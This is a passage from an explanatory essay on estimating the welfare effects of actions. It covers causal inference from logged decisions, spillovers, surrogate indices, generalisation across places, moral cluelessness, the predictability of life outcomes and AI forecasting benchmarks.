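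eBay ran into this problem when it compared users who had switched to a new version of a product with users who hadn't (*Causal Inference in Repeated Observational Studies*, 2015). The new version seemed to raise a measure of customer satisfaction by more than 30%. Adjusting for users' characteristics reduced the estimate to between 10% and 14%, but nobody at the company believed either figure. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, had more success. They studied a software feature that one group of users got at random and a similar group could choose to switch on. They could recover the effect from the group that had a choice, but only with careful modelling.

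The operator of an AI system has an advantage over an outside researcher, because it can record how the system decides. For each decision, it should store the information the system used, the actions available and the probability with which the system chose each one. The propensity score is then known exactly, and the system's own choices no longer cause unmeasured confounding. (The same record helps in estimating how a different decision rule would have performed.)

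This works only if the probabilities stay below 100%. If the system always gives people of a certain type the same action, there is no overlap, meaning no similar people who got a different action to compare them with. Deliberately randomising a small share of decisions solves the problem. If 5% of the people who would normally get a course get counselling instead, each of them stands in for 19 who took the course.

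Logging can't remove confounding from people's own choices. Logs can record the probability that the system offered someone a course, but not why the person accepted, or why one user talks to a chatbot for three hours a day and another for five minutes. An operator can therefore estimate the effect of offering the course much more safely than the effect of taking it.

### Checks to run before trusting an estimate

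The easiest check is a placebo outcome. The employment service could estimate the course's effect on earnings two years *before* the course, using only features from even earlier. A clear effect would mean that the groups already differed in ways those features don't capture. The main estimate could still be right, because the main analysis can also adjust for more recent earnings, but the service should then have some other reason to believe it. An estimate near zero is encouraging but isn't proof, since the groups may have differed in something that hadn't yet affected their earnings.

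Sensitivity analysis measures how much unmeasured confounding would overturn a result. Suppose motivated people earn €4,000 more than unmotivated people with the same records. The €1,300 effect in the table would disappear if the share of motivated people were 32.5 percentage points higher on the course than among similar people who didn't take it, since 0.325 × €4,000 = €1,300. Someone who knows how caseworkers pick people can judge whether a gap that large is likely.

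Chetty and colleagues estimated that Year Up United had larger effects at times and places where it put more trainees into jobs in the field they had trained for. An increase of one standard deviation in that placement rate was associated with a gain $1,955 larger. Even if all the bias in their estimates had been correlated with placement rates, it could have produced at most $1,717 of this difference, so bias could explain most of the pattern but not all of it.

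A benchmark trial is the strongest check. The service assigns a small share of its places by lottery, estimates the effect from the lottery and from its ordinary records, and compares the two. Some of the gap will be luck, which has to be subtracted. In the 37 training trials, the typical gap was $2,333. The typical sampling error was $1,366 in the trials' control groups and $795 in the predictions that replaced them, so

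bias = √(2,333² − 1,366² − 795²) ≈ $1,717.

A single benchmark gives a much rougher estimate of the bias. With 1,000 people in each arm and a standard deviation of €10,000 in earnings, the trial's standard error is about €450, so the benchmark would probably reveal a bias of €1,500 but miss one of €500. The result also applies only while the service keeps choosing people in the same way. If the service replaces its caseworkers with a model, or retrains the model, the bias can change and the service needs a new benchmark.

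## Effects on other people, in later years and in new places

A benchmark trial checks an estimate only for the people, years and place it covers, but much of an action's effect on welfare can fall outside those limits. For example, people who take a job-training course might get jobs that would otherwise have gone to others, the course might raise trainees' earnings for decades, or it might have no effect in the next town. A sound one-year estimate for the trainees wouldn't reveal any of this.

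### Other people

A spillover is an effect of an action on people who did not receive it. The notation Y(1) and Y(0) cannot represent spillovers. A fuller notation is Y(z, p), where z is 1 if the person gets the action and 0 if they don't, and p is the share of people around them who get it. A trial within one town compares Y(1, p) with Y(0, p), but the agency wants to compare both with Y(0, 0), the outcome if nobody gets the action.

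The difference matters most when people compete. If job-search help only moves people up the queue for a fixed number of jobs, those who get help find work sooner, and the control group finds work later than it would have without the programme. The gap between the groups then exaggerates the gain to those who got help, and the evaluation doesn't subtract what the others lost, so a programme that created no jobs could look like a success.

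Researchers can measure spillovers by randomising whole communities as well as individuals. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, did this in 235 French labour markets. They first randomly assigned each market a share of eligible jobseekers to be offered help: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. They then randomly chose which jobseekers would get the offer. The jobseekers were young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. The help came from private agencies, which earned most of their fee only if a client found a lasting job and kept it. The researchers could compare jobseekers who were not offered help with jobseekers in markets that had no programme, to see how helping some people affected the others.

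After eight months, among people who had been unemployed at the start, the chance of having a stable job differed as follows:

| Comparison | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Offered help, against others in the same markets | +2.5 |
| Not offered help, against people in markets with no programme | −2.1 |
| Offered help, against people in markets with no programme | +0.4 |

An ordinary trial would have reported only the 2.5. The 0.4 is too small to distinguish from zero.

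Many people turned the offer down, so the effect on those who took part was larger than the average effect on everyone offered the programme. Compared with others in the same markets, 57 more of every 1,000 participants had found stable jobs. But the programme had also lowered the share of people without help who found stable jobs by 2.1 percentage points, so compared with having no programme, participants gained only 36 jobs per 1,000. There were about 2,300 untreated jobseekers for every 1,000 participants, so the 2.1-point drop meant 48 jobs lost among them. The net result is a loss of 12 jobs per 1,000 participants, though the margin of error easily includes zero. Someone who ignored spillovers would have concluded that every €100,000 spent on the programme put 9.7 more people in work. By 12 months, the participants' advantage over others in the same markets had also disappeared.

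The evidence of displacement is weaker than these totals suggest. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, it appeared among men but not women, and it didn't clearly grow as the share of people offered help rose. One reason it didn't may be that eligible graduates averaged only 19% of young jobseekers, so offering help to three quarters of them instead of a quarter raised the share of all young jobseekers offered help by less than ten points. The best evidence for displacement comes from high-unemployment areas after the 2008 recession began, where people without help were 7.7 points less likely to have a stable job. Crépon and colleagues found no significant loss elsewhere, a pattern that competition for scarce jobs would produce. They had no data on older or less educated jobseekers, who may also have been displaced.

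An AI system that coaches jobseekers could have the same problem on a larger scale, because it can help every applicant for a job at once. A trial that compared its users with non-users would partly measure an advantage that disappears when everyone has the system.

Spillovers can also be good for people. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied grants of about $1,000 that the charity GiveDirectly gave to more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya. One of the researchers co-founded GiveDirectly. The study covered 653 villages, grouped into clusters, and the researchers randomly chose whether one third or two thirds of the villages in each cluster would get grants. In the chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof, a simple sign of poverty, got the money. At the programme's peak, the grants were worth more than 15% of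 the local economy.

About a year and a half after the grants began, recipients were spending $339 more a year than they would have without the programme, after adjusting for Kenyan prices. Households that had received nothing were spending $335 more, and both increases were about 13%. The extra money had gone to local shops and mills, whose owners and workers then had more to spend. The researchers estimate that each dollar given raised local economic output by about $2.50 over 29 months. The standard error is about $1.40, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger, though they are more confident that it is above zero.

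Comparing villages that got grants with villages that didn't would have missed most of this. That method underestimates recipients' gain, at $294, because the comparison villages also gained, and it leaves out any benefit to non-recipients. The researchers estimate that non-recipients accounted for 82% of households' contribution to the multiplier, measured by spending.

The choice of welfare measure changes who seems to have benefited. Recipients' psychological wellbeing improved, but Egger and colleagues found no significant change in non-recipients' wellbeing, even though non-recipients' spending had risen as much as recipients'. Their wellbeing may have risen by too little to detect.

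The French and Kenyan spillovers probably had opposite signs because jobs were scarce in France while Kenyan businesses had spare capacity. The average Kenyan shop or workshop served 1.9 customers an hour, so it could sell more without hiring or raising its prices. Local prices rose by only 0.1% on average. The money also came from donors abroad. A government that taxed its citizens to pay for grants would reduce spending elsewhere, and one that printed the money might cause inflation. The researchers warn against assuming that a national programme would have the same effect.

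Randomising communities is expensive, because people in the same community tend to have similar outcomes and each extra person therefore adds less information. If a trial includes m people from each community, the number it needs grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between communities. With 100 people per village and ρ = 0.05, the factor is about 6. A trial that needed 6,300 people in each arm to detect a 0.1-point change in life satisfaction would then need more than 37,000. The communities also have to be far enough apart. In the Kenyan study, the average household lived within 2 km of seven other villages, so the researchers had to measure how much money had reached each household's neighbourhood, as well as its own village.

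### Later years

Assuming that an early effect will last is risky, since the French gains disappeared within a year and most of the Rwandan gains had halved after three and a half years. But if an agency waited ten years for each result, the programmes it was comparing would have ended by the time it could choose between them.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, offer a way to predict the late effect from early ones. An early outcome used to predict a later one is called a surrogate outcome. Their method needs a trial with early outcomes and a separate set of older records that contains both early and late outcomes. The records needn't show who received any treatment. The analyst first uses the records to predict the late outcome from several early ones:

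index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

where Y is the late outcome, S the early outcomes and X a person's background. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the trial. The difference between the average index in the treatment group and in the control group is the predicted long-term effect.

Suppose the employment service's old records show that each extra month worked in year one goes with €150 more in earnings in year ten, and that a vocational certificate goes with €1,200 more. In a trial, the training course adds one month of work in the first year and raises the share of people with a certificate by 30 percentage points. Its predicted effect on earnings in year ten is 1 × €150 + 0.30 × €1,200, or €510. Officials can use the records to decide how much weight to give each early outcome, instead of guessing.

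The prediction is right only if the treatment affects the late outcome entirely through the early outcomes. This surrogacy assumption requires that treatment be unrelated to the late outcome among people with the same early outcomes and background. The link between early and late outcomes must also be the same in the records as in the trial, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Researchers can't check either assumption until they have the trial's late outcomes.

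Surrogacy fails if the action affects the late outcome by another route. Smaller school classes may raise adult earnings partly by improving social skills, which test scores don't capture, so an index built from test scores would predict too small a gain. An index can also predict too large a gain, as in Athey and colleagues' example of predicting purchases from clicks on ads. In records of informative ads, people who click are often interested in the product and go on to buy it. A clickbait ad raises clicks without raising interest, so the index would predict sales that never happen. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce this error, because people tricked into clicking soon leave.

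Confounding can make the assumption false even when there is no other route. If people with certificates earn more partly because they are more diligent, giving someone a certificate will raise their earnings by less than €1,200, so the €510 figure is too high.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work in the late 1980s. A randomised trial had followed people for nine years. The researchers treated Riverside as a new trial whose later results were still unknown, and used the records of 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the older data. The programme actually raised employment in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The table shows what analysts would have predicted at various stages.

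| Data available | Prediction if the early effect lasts | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index came close to the true figure, seven and a half years early. Assuming that the early effect would last gave almost twice the true figure. The index did similarly well for earnings, predicting a rise of $239 a quarter compared with a measured rise of $249. It worked even though the Riverside programme pushed people to take any job and the others emphasised training more.

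However, the researchers already knew the long-term effect, so they could see that six quarters were enough and one was far too few. An analyst with a new programme wouldn't know how long to wait. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library showing which early outcomes have successfully predicted which late ones. This test would be one entry, supporting the use of six quarters of work records for similar job programmes. It offers little guidance on which early outcomes would predict life satisfaction in ten years.

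The index did less well in a wider test. *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term* compares its predictions with measured results from nine long trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 SD on average, probably because the early data missed some of the ways the programmes worked. Better prediction in the older records didn't reduce the bias, so an analyst can't judge an index by how well it fits those records.

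The same comparison found that the index's standard errors were about half as large as those from the measured long-term outcomes, because the index leaves out the luck that affects people's lives in later years. This can make a biased prediction more accurate than a real measurement. If the bias is 0.05 SD and the index's standard error is 52% of the trial's, the index has the smaller typical error whenever

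0.05² + (0.52 × SE)² < SE²,

which means whenever the trial's standard error is above about 0.06 SD. A simple trial with fewer than about 580 people in each arm falls into that range. For a small trial, then, an agency might do better to use the index even if it could wait.

The researchers suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That assumption is safer for the kinds of programme they studied than for help that only speeds up a job search. In France, people with a stable job at eight months presumably tended to do better later than people without one, so an index based on that outcome would probably have predicted a lasting gain that never happened.

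Effects can instead grow over time when a programme gives people something to build on. Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma (2021), in *Long-Term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program*, followed very poor households in West Bengal for ten years after a randomised trial gave some of them an asset, usually livestock, with training and a small allowance. Those households' gains grew for the first seven years and lasted to year ten. Over the ten years, the programme raised consumption by 0.6 standard deviations and income by 0.3. Jayachandran and Olken (2026), in *Program Report*, chart its results at 18 months and after three, seven and ten years, and an agency that had judged it at 18 months would have undervalued it.

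Part of the later gain came from family members moving away for better-paid work. An analyst could hardly have predicted this from data on livestock and farm income at 18 months, so an index would probably have missed it. The Indian and French results also show why no fixed correction, such as halving every early effect, will work. An analyst needs some idea of whether the programme gives people resources they can keep using or an early advantage that will disappear as others catch up.

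### New places and larger scale

Agencies usually want to use evidence from other places. *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) compared results from more than 600 papers on 20 types of development programme. For a typical programme and outcome, someone using the other studies to guess whether a further study's effect would be positive or negative would have been right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

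An average over many sites can be precise and still say little about the next site. Suppose studies in many towns find that a programme raises life satisfaction by 0.10 SD on average, with a standard error of 0.02, and that the true effect varies between towns with a standard deviation of 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for the *average* effect is

0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.02, or 0.06 to 0.14.

For a new town, the agency needs a prediction interval, which also allows for the variation between towns:

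0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.02² + 0.10²), or about −0.10 to 0.30.

If effects follow a bell curve, the programme would do harm in about one town in six, although it is almost certain to help on average. More studies of the same kind would barely change this estimate. Even if they halved the standard error to 0.01, the prediction interval would still be −0.10 to 0.30 after rounding, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between towns.

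An AI system that takes its estimates from published averages will therefore be overconfident if it reports the narrower interval, rather than the wider one, for a single town. The narrower interval, 0.06 to 0.14, is right for the total effect of a national agency that runs the programme in hundreds of towns like those in the studies, because the agency will get roughly the average.

The town can narrow its interval by running a small trial. With 200 people in each arm, the local estimate would have a standard error of 0.10 SD, too large to be much use alone. Combining it with the evidence from elsewhere would reduce the uncertainty from about ±0.20 SD to about ±0.14 SD. The town can also find out why effects vary. In France, the state of the local labour market predicted how much the programme harmed other jobseekers, so an agency in a depressed area had reason to expect worse results than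 average. Where nobody knows why effects vary, developers can ask a language model to forecast the effect in a new setting, though its forecasts also need testing.

Scaling up a programme can change its effect even in the same place. A pilot that helps 100 jobseekers has little effect on other people's chances of finding work, but a programme for 100,000 may fill many jobs that others would have got. A different organisation may also run the larger programme. Vivalt found that government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after controlling for study size.

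Trials of nudges, which are small changes such as a reminder or a simpler form, give the clearest measure of how much results can shrink. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two American units that design nudges for government agencies. On average, nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 points in the government trials.

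DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the academic and government results to selective publication, rather than to nudges failing when governments use them. Journals had mostly published the trials with impressive results, and many of those trials were so small that only an exaggerated estimate could be statistically significant. The academic averages were therefore probably too high even for academic settings. Differences in the kinds of nudge explain most of the rest of the gap. An agency can get a better estimate from a complete set of trials, including those that found no effect. A nudge that raises take-up by 1.4 percentage points can still be worthwhile, because sending a letter costs very little.

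### Effects nobody tracks

Even a study that randomises whole towns and follows them for ten years can't measure what happens after it ends. A jobseeker who takes a course in another city may meet a different partner there and have different children, whose descendants will affect other people for centuries. The surrogate index can't estimate effects that distant, because no records link people's early outcomes to what happens to the world 500 years later.

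The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that such effects are a serious problem for consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman's life. A hundred generations later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Sparing her seemed obviously good, but its total consequences included the Holocaust. Many ordinary acts affect who is born, and the consequences then multiply. The effects anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so if the right act depends on the total, people almost never know which act is right.

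The usual reply is that people should choose by expected value, which weights each possible consequence by its probability. The bandit had no reason to think that sparing the woman was more likely than killing her to lead to a tyrant. If the unforeseeable effects are as likely to favour one act as the other, they cancel out in expectation, and the choice depends on the foreseeable effects.

In the invented employment service, giving a cash grant to each of the 10,000 jobseekers produces 2,000 WELLBYs in the first year. Suppose the unforeseeable effects have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 million WELLBYs. The chance that the grants turn out better overall than doing nothing is then only about 50.008%, so Lenman is right that the service has almost no idea which choice will turn out best. But the expected value of the grants is 2,000 WELLBYs higher than that of doing nothing,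 which is a reason to give them. Lenman doubts this reply because it relies on a controversial principle of probability, which treats unknown possibilities as equally likely. Not knowing which of two outcomes is more likely isn't evidence that they are equally likely.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), defends the reply for cases like the bandit's, where every story about a distant disaster is matched by an equally plausible story with the opposite outcome. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. In harder cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect large indirect effects, and the reasons conflict. For example, a charity that prevents malaria deaths may change the size of the future population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good for the world and that it would be bad, and nobody knows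 how to weigh them. These effects don't cancel out by symmetry, because the arguments on each side are different and there is no reason to think them equally strong.

In the example, complex cluelessness would mean that reasonable assumptions put the average long-run effect of the grants anywhere from −5,000 to +5,000 WELLBYs. Adding the 2,000 from the first year gives a total between −3,000 and +7,000. Greaves considers representing this uncertainty with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Giving the grants is then better than withholding them under some of the probabilities and worse under others, so choosing requires a further rule. A rule that allows any act favoured by some probability in the range would permit either choice.

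One response is to insist on a single best guess, because people have to act anyway, and someone who gives the grants is already acting on a guess that they do more good than harm. But without evidence, a best guess may only reflect the mood or ideology of whoever makes it. Tyler Cowen argues in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006) that a large enough benefit in the near future still counts in favour of an act, however uncertain its other effects are. This is convincing for a programme that would save many lives, but less so for one whose near-term gain is a tenth of a point of life satisfaction.

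Lenman concludes instead that people aren't morally answerable for consequences they couldn't have foreseen. An agency might like this view, because it could then judge its software only by the effects on the people it serves. But more effects become foreseeable as researchers learn more. Even before the French experiment, economists had suggested why other jobseekers might be harmed, so an official had no good reason to treat that harm as one of many unknowns that would cancel out. Similarly, when hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot for company, the effects on their friends and families have a plausible direction, and researchers could measure them.

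## How predictable social outcomes are

Predictions of social outcomes often fail, even over a few years. How much that matters to an agency depends on whether it wants to predict one person's future, a public event such as a recession, or the average effect of an action. Researchers can be bad at one of these tasks and good at another.

### Individual lives and average effects

Suppose half of a large group of jobseekers get an action that raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points, and life satisfaction in the group has an SD of 2. Variance is the square of the SD, and the share of it that the action explains is

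p(1 − p)δ² / σ² = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² / 2² = 0.0025, or 0.25%,

where p is the share of people who get the action, δ is its effect and σ is the SD. Someone who knew only who had got the action would predict each person's life satisfaction with a typical error of 1.9975 points, compared with 2 points for someone who knew nothing.

The average effect can still be estimated precisely. If people are randomly assigned to two groups of 100,000, and only one group gets the action, the standard error is about 0.009 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.22. Marriages, illnesses and bad weeks cause most of the other 99.75% of the variance, but they affect both groups about equally, so they nearly cancel out when the group averages are compared.

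We can also predict an outcome well without knowing whether an action affects it. People's answers last year might explain 36% of the variance in their answers this year, 144 times as much as the action explains, but last year's answers don't show whether the action works.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers can predict individual lives. It used a survey of children born around 2000 in large American cities, many of them to unmarried parents. The organisers gave research teams 12,942 pieces of information about the families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The data covered 4,242 families, and 160 teams submitted predictions, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka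 (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*.

The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen. They used R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect model. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best R² for grades was 0.19, which means the typical error was only 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average grade for every child. The other five outcomes were also hard to predict. Simple models with a few variables often did about as well as complicated ones.

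Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

Here f(X) is the model's prediction of the outcome Y from the recorded information X. The irreducible error, E[Var(Y | X)], arises because people with identical records have different outcomes. The rest is learning error, which arises because the model's prediction differs from the true average outcome for people with those records.

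For example, suppose two children have the same records, and one gets a grade average of 2.0 and the other 3.0. The best possible prediction for both is 2.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. A model that predicts 2.7 for both has an average squared error of 0.29, of which 0.25 is irreducible and 0.04 is learning error that a better algorithm can remove.

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families. They chose many of them because the child's grades had been much better or worse than the most accurate model predicted, and they didn't tell the main interviewer which families these were.

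Some of the causes came after the survey at age nine. The father of a girl the researchers call Bella died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. A boy called Charles attended an online school and spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15. His grades recovered once his mother made him work upstairs.

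Other causes already existed by age nine, but the survey had missed them or recorded them too crudely. Lola had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school each morning, and grandparents who gave her an address in a better school district. The model predicted an average of 3.04 for her, and she got 3.75. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the worst answer available. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. The model predicted an average of 2.71 for her, and she got 1.25.

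These stories can't show how much of the total error each cause accounts for. People can usually explain a bad year afterwards, and plenty of children lose a parent without failing at school. The interviews are better evidence that there was no easy fix, because the researchers didn't find a few missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Asking about every helpful neighbour would reduce the irreducible error, but the model would then have to learn the effects of more features from the same few thousand families. Even if all 12,942 existing features were yes-or-no questions, they would allow 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

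### Whether there is a ceiling

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that nobody can prove a ceiling on how predictable lives are. Part of any prediction error comes from ignorance, which better data or models could remove, and part may come from real randomness. A failed prediction doesn't show how much of the error came from each, so researchers can say only how predictable an outcome is, and how much error is "irreducible", with current data and technology.

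Predictability also depends on the exact question. Yan and Rahal point out that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now, and that predicting whether someone will have a child is a different problem from predicting when.

The Challenge may make lives look less predictable than they are. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the families were poorer than average and faced more uncertainty, that adolescence is a volatile time, and that 4,242 families is a small sample for so many features. They cite research on people in their 40s in which predictions of hourly wages reached an R² of 0.53, although total income and employment were still hard to predict. Unusual data can also improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models using essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted both outcomes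 nearly as well as, or better than, genomics or expert assessment.

Population registers, in which some governments keep records on every resident, solve the problem of small samples. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a model trained on Danish labour and health records that predicted mortality with an accuracy of about 78%, better than simpler models. This figure isn't comparable with an R². Few working-age adults die in any given year, so predicting that nobody will die is right far more than 78% of the time. The model's accuracy is therefore impressive only on a test where deaths are much more common. So far, registers have improved predictions, but individual lives are still far from fully predictable.

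Yan and Rahal are right about the logic, but an agency that has to act this year can do little with their argument. No failed prediction could refute the claim that better data would make lives predictable. Better data may also arrive too late. A school could have predicted Charles's bad term by recording where he sat, but only once the term had started. Much of the gain from newer information comes from predicting less far ahead, which leaves less time to help.

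A prediction with a low R² can still be useful. R² is hard to compare between outcomes that differ in how common they are, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which reports that about 6% of families in the Challenge's training data had been evicted. Suppose a model could identify a tenth of families with a 30% risk of eviction, while the rest had a risk of 3.3%. Its R² would be only about 0.11, but that tenth would include half of the families who were later evicted. An agency that could afford to help one family in ten would find such a model very useful, provided the help worked for those families.

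### When people copy one another

Many outcomes also depend on what other people do. The best evidence on how much this limits prediction comes from an experiment that repeated the same social process several times. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up a website called Music Lab, where more than 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors chose without knowing what anyone else had chosen. The researchers randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

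Every world started with the same songs, no downloads and the same mix of listeners, but the hits were different. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. Success became even harder to predict when the researchers made other people's choices more prominent by listing the songs in order of downloads.

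So a forecaster who knew exactly how much people liked each song could not have predicted which ones would become hits. Small accidents in who arrived early and what they clicked on grew as later visitors followed those early choices. But in all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently. Social influence therefore had a predictable effect on inequality, even though the success of a particular song like "Lockdown" was unpredictable.

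Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues looked for the same limit outside the laboratory in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016). They used information about the author, the content and the success of earlier posts to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter, but their best models explained less than half of the variance. To check whether more data would have helped, they simulated posts spreading through an artificial network similar to Twitter. Much better predictions were possible in theory, but only if all the posts were equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. Slight differences in appeal, or a slight error in measuring it, substantially lowered the limit on accuracy.

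The simulation partly answers Yan and Rahal, because it gives a reason to expect a ceiling instead of inferring one from failure. But the ceiling is for a simulated network, and real networks may differ. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern. When the parts of a system interact, a stimulus can grow or die out, so researchers may be able to work out how stimulus and response are usually related without being able to predict the response to any single stimulus.

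This means an agency can rely less on averages. The 0.2-point effect was easy to measure because the group contained 200,000 people whose outcomes didn't depend on one another. In Music Lab, people within a world influenced one another, so 14,000 people provided only eight observations of which song becomes a hit. An agency that launches one national campaign to change how people drink or save, and relies on them to copy their friends, gets a single observation. It may know what such campaigns achieve on average and still be badly wrong about this one, just as a town can be wrong to expect the average result of other towns. An AI system that sends a million separate reminders to people who mostly don't discuss them can rely on the average much more.

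### Public events

AI systems have improved faster at forecasting public events than at forecasting individual lives. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares how well AI systems and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, estimate the probability of future events. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event.

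In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine their reasoning. The p-value for the difference between this system and the superforecasters was 0.41, and for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind it was between 0.14 and 0.16. A large p-value means that the data can't distinguish two forecasters, which is weaker than showing that they are equally good.

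Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, so the institute had to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone, although research suggests they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

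Another objection is that the scores may partly reflect the market's forecasts rather than the forecasters' own skill. For questions taken from markets, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price, which is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting that price. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better. The benchmark's own test models scored 68.1 when they saw the price, compared with 70.9 for copying it. Without the price they scored 51.5, barely above the 50 they would get by answering 50% to every question.

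Dominus also tested 527 entries separately. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better, including the superforecasters. This test is harsh because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price in the question. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to showing an advantage over the market. The result therefore casts more doubt on the weaker systems than on the claim that the best ones match people.

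A fairer comparison uses people who forecast at the same time as the machines. The forecasting site Metaculus runs such a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, and in the spring 2026 round it hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

using the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, which means that they typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The score rose to −1.25 in spring 2026. By summer it was −0.26, a gap of about 0.3%, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports. That is far too small to distinguish from zero, although professionals still took the top four places in the individual rankings.

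In September, a bot also won the summer Metaculus Cup, though its hundreds of opponents weren't necessarily the best human forecasters (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The contests show that the best AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people, at least a few months ahead. Competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test their forecasts over several years.

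It is unclear how much further forecasters can improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets' errors were only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sport and 6% smaller for film takings. These small gains might mean that forecasters are already close to the limit, though sport is a poor guide to how predictable the rest of the world is, because leagues use drafts and salary caps to keep matches close. The post gives about a 70% chance that AI will go well beyond the best human forecasters.

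A system that is good at forecasting events isn't necessarily good at forecasting the effects of actions, because of confounding. Voters tend to throw out governments when the economy is already weak, so a forecaster could correctly expect a weak economy after an opposition victory even if the opposition does no harm. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse even on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary questions. Developers therefore have to test forecasts of the effects of actions separately.

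### What a welfare-predicting system needs to predict

An employment service needs to know average effects, either for all its jobseekers or for groups of them. It doesn't need to predict which individuals will do well, so the poor results of the Fragile Families Challenge are no reason to stop trying to estimate those averages.

The service needs forecasts of events only when an event would change which action is best, and even then a rough forecast may be enough. Suppose a training course raises life satisfaction by 0.10 points in normal times but lowers it by 0.05 in a recession, when there are too few jobs for the people who finish it. Counselling raises it by 0.05 points either way. If q is the chance of a recession, training is the better choice when

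0.10 × (1 − q) − 0.05 × q > 0.05,

which means when q is below one third. A service that believes the chance is somewhere between 10% and 25% can choose training without settling on a figure. It would gain more from checking that the course really does harm in a recession.

Predictions about individuals become dangerous when someone uses them against those individuals. In the invented eviction example, seven out of ten families in the high-risk group would never be evicted. If an agency offers the whole group help with the rent, its mistakes cost some money. If landlords use the same scores to refuse tenants, most of the families they turn away would have kept their homes.

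## Training models to forecast the effects of actions

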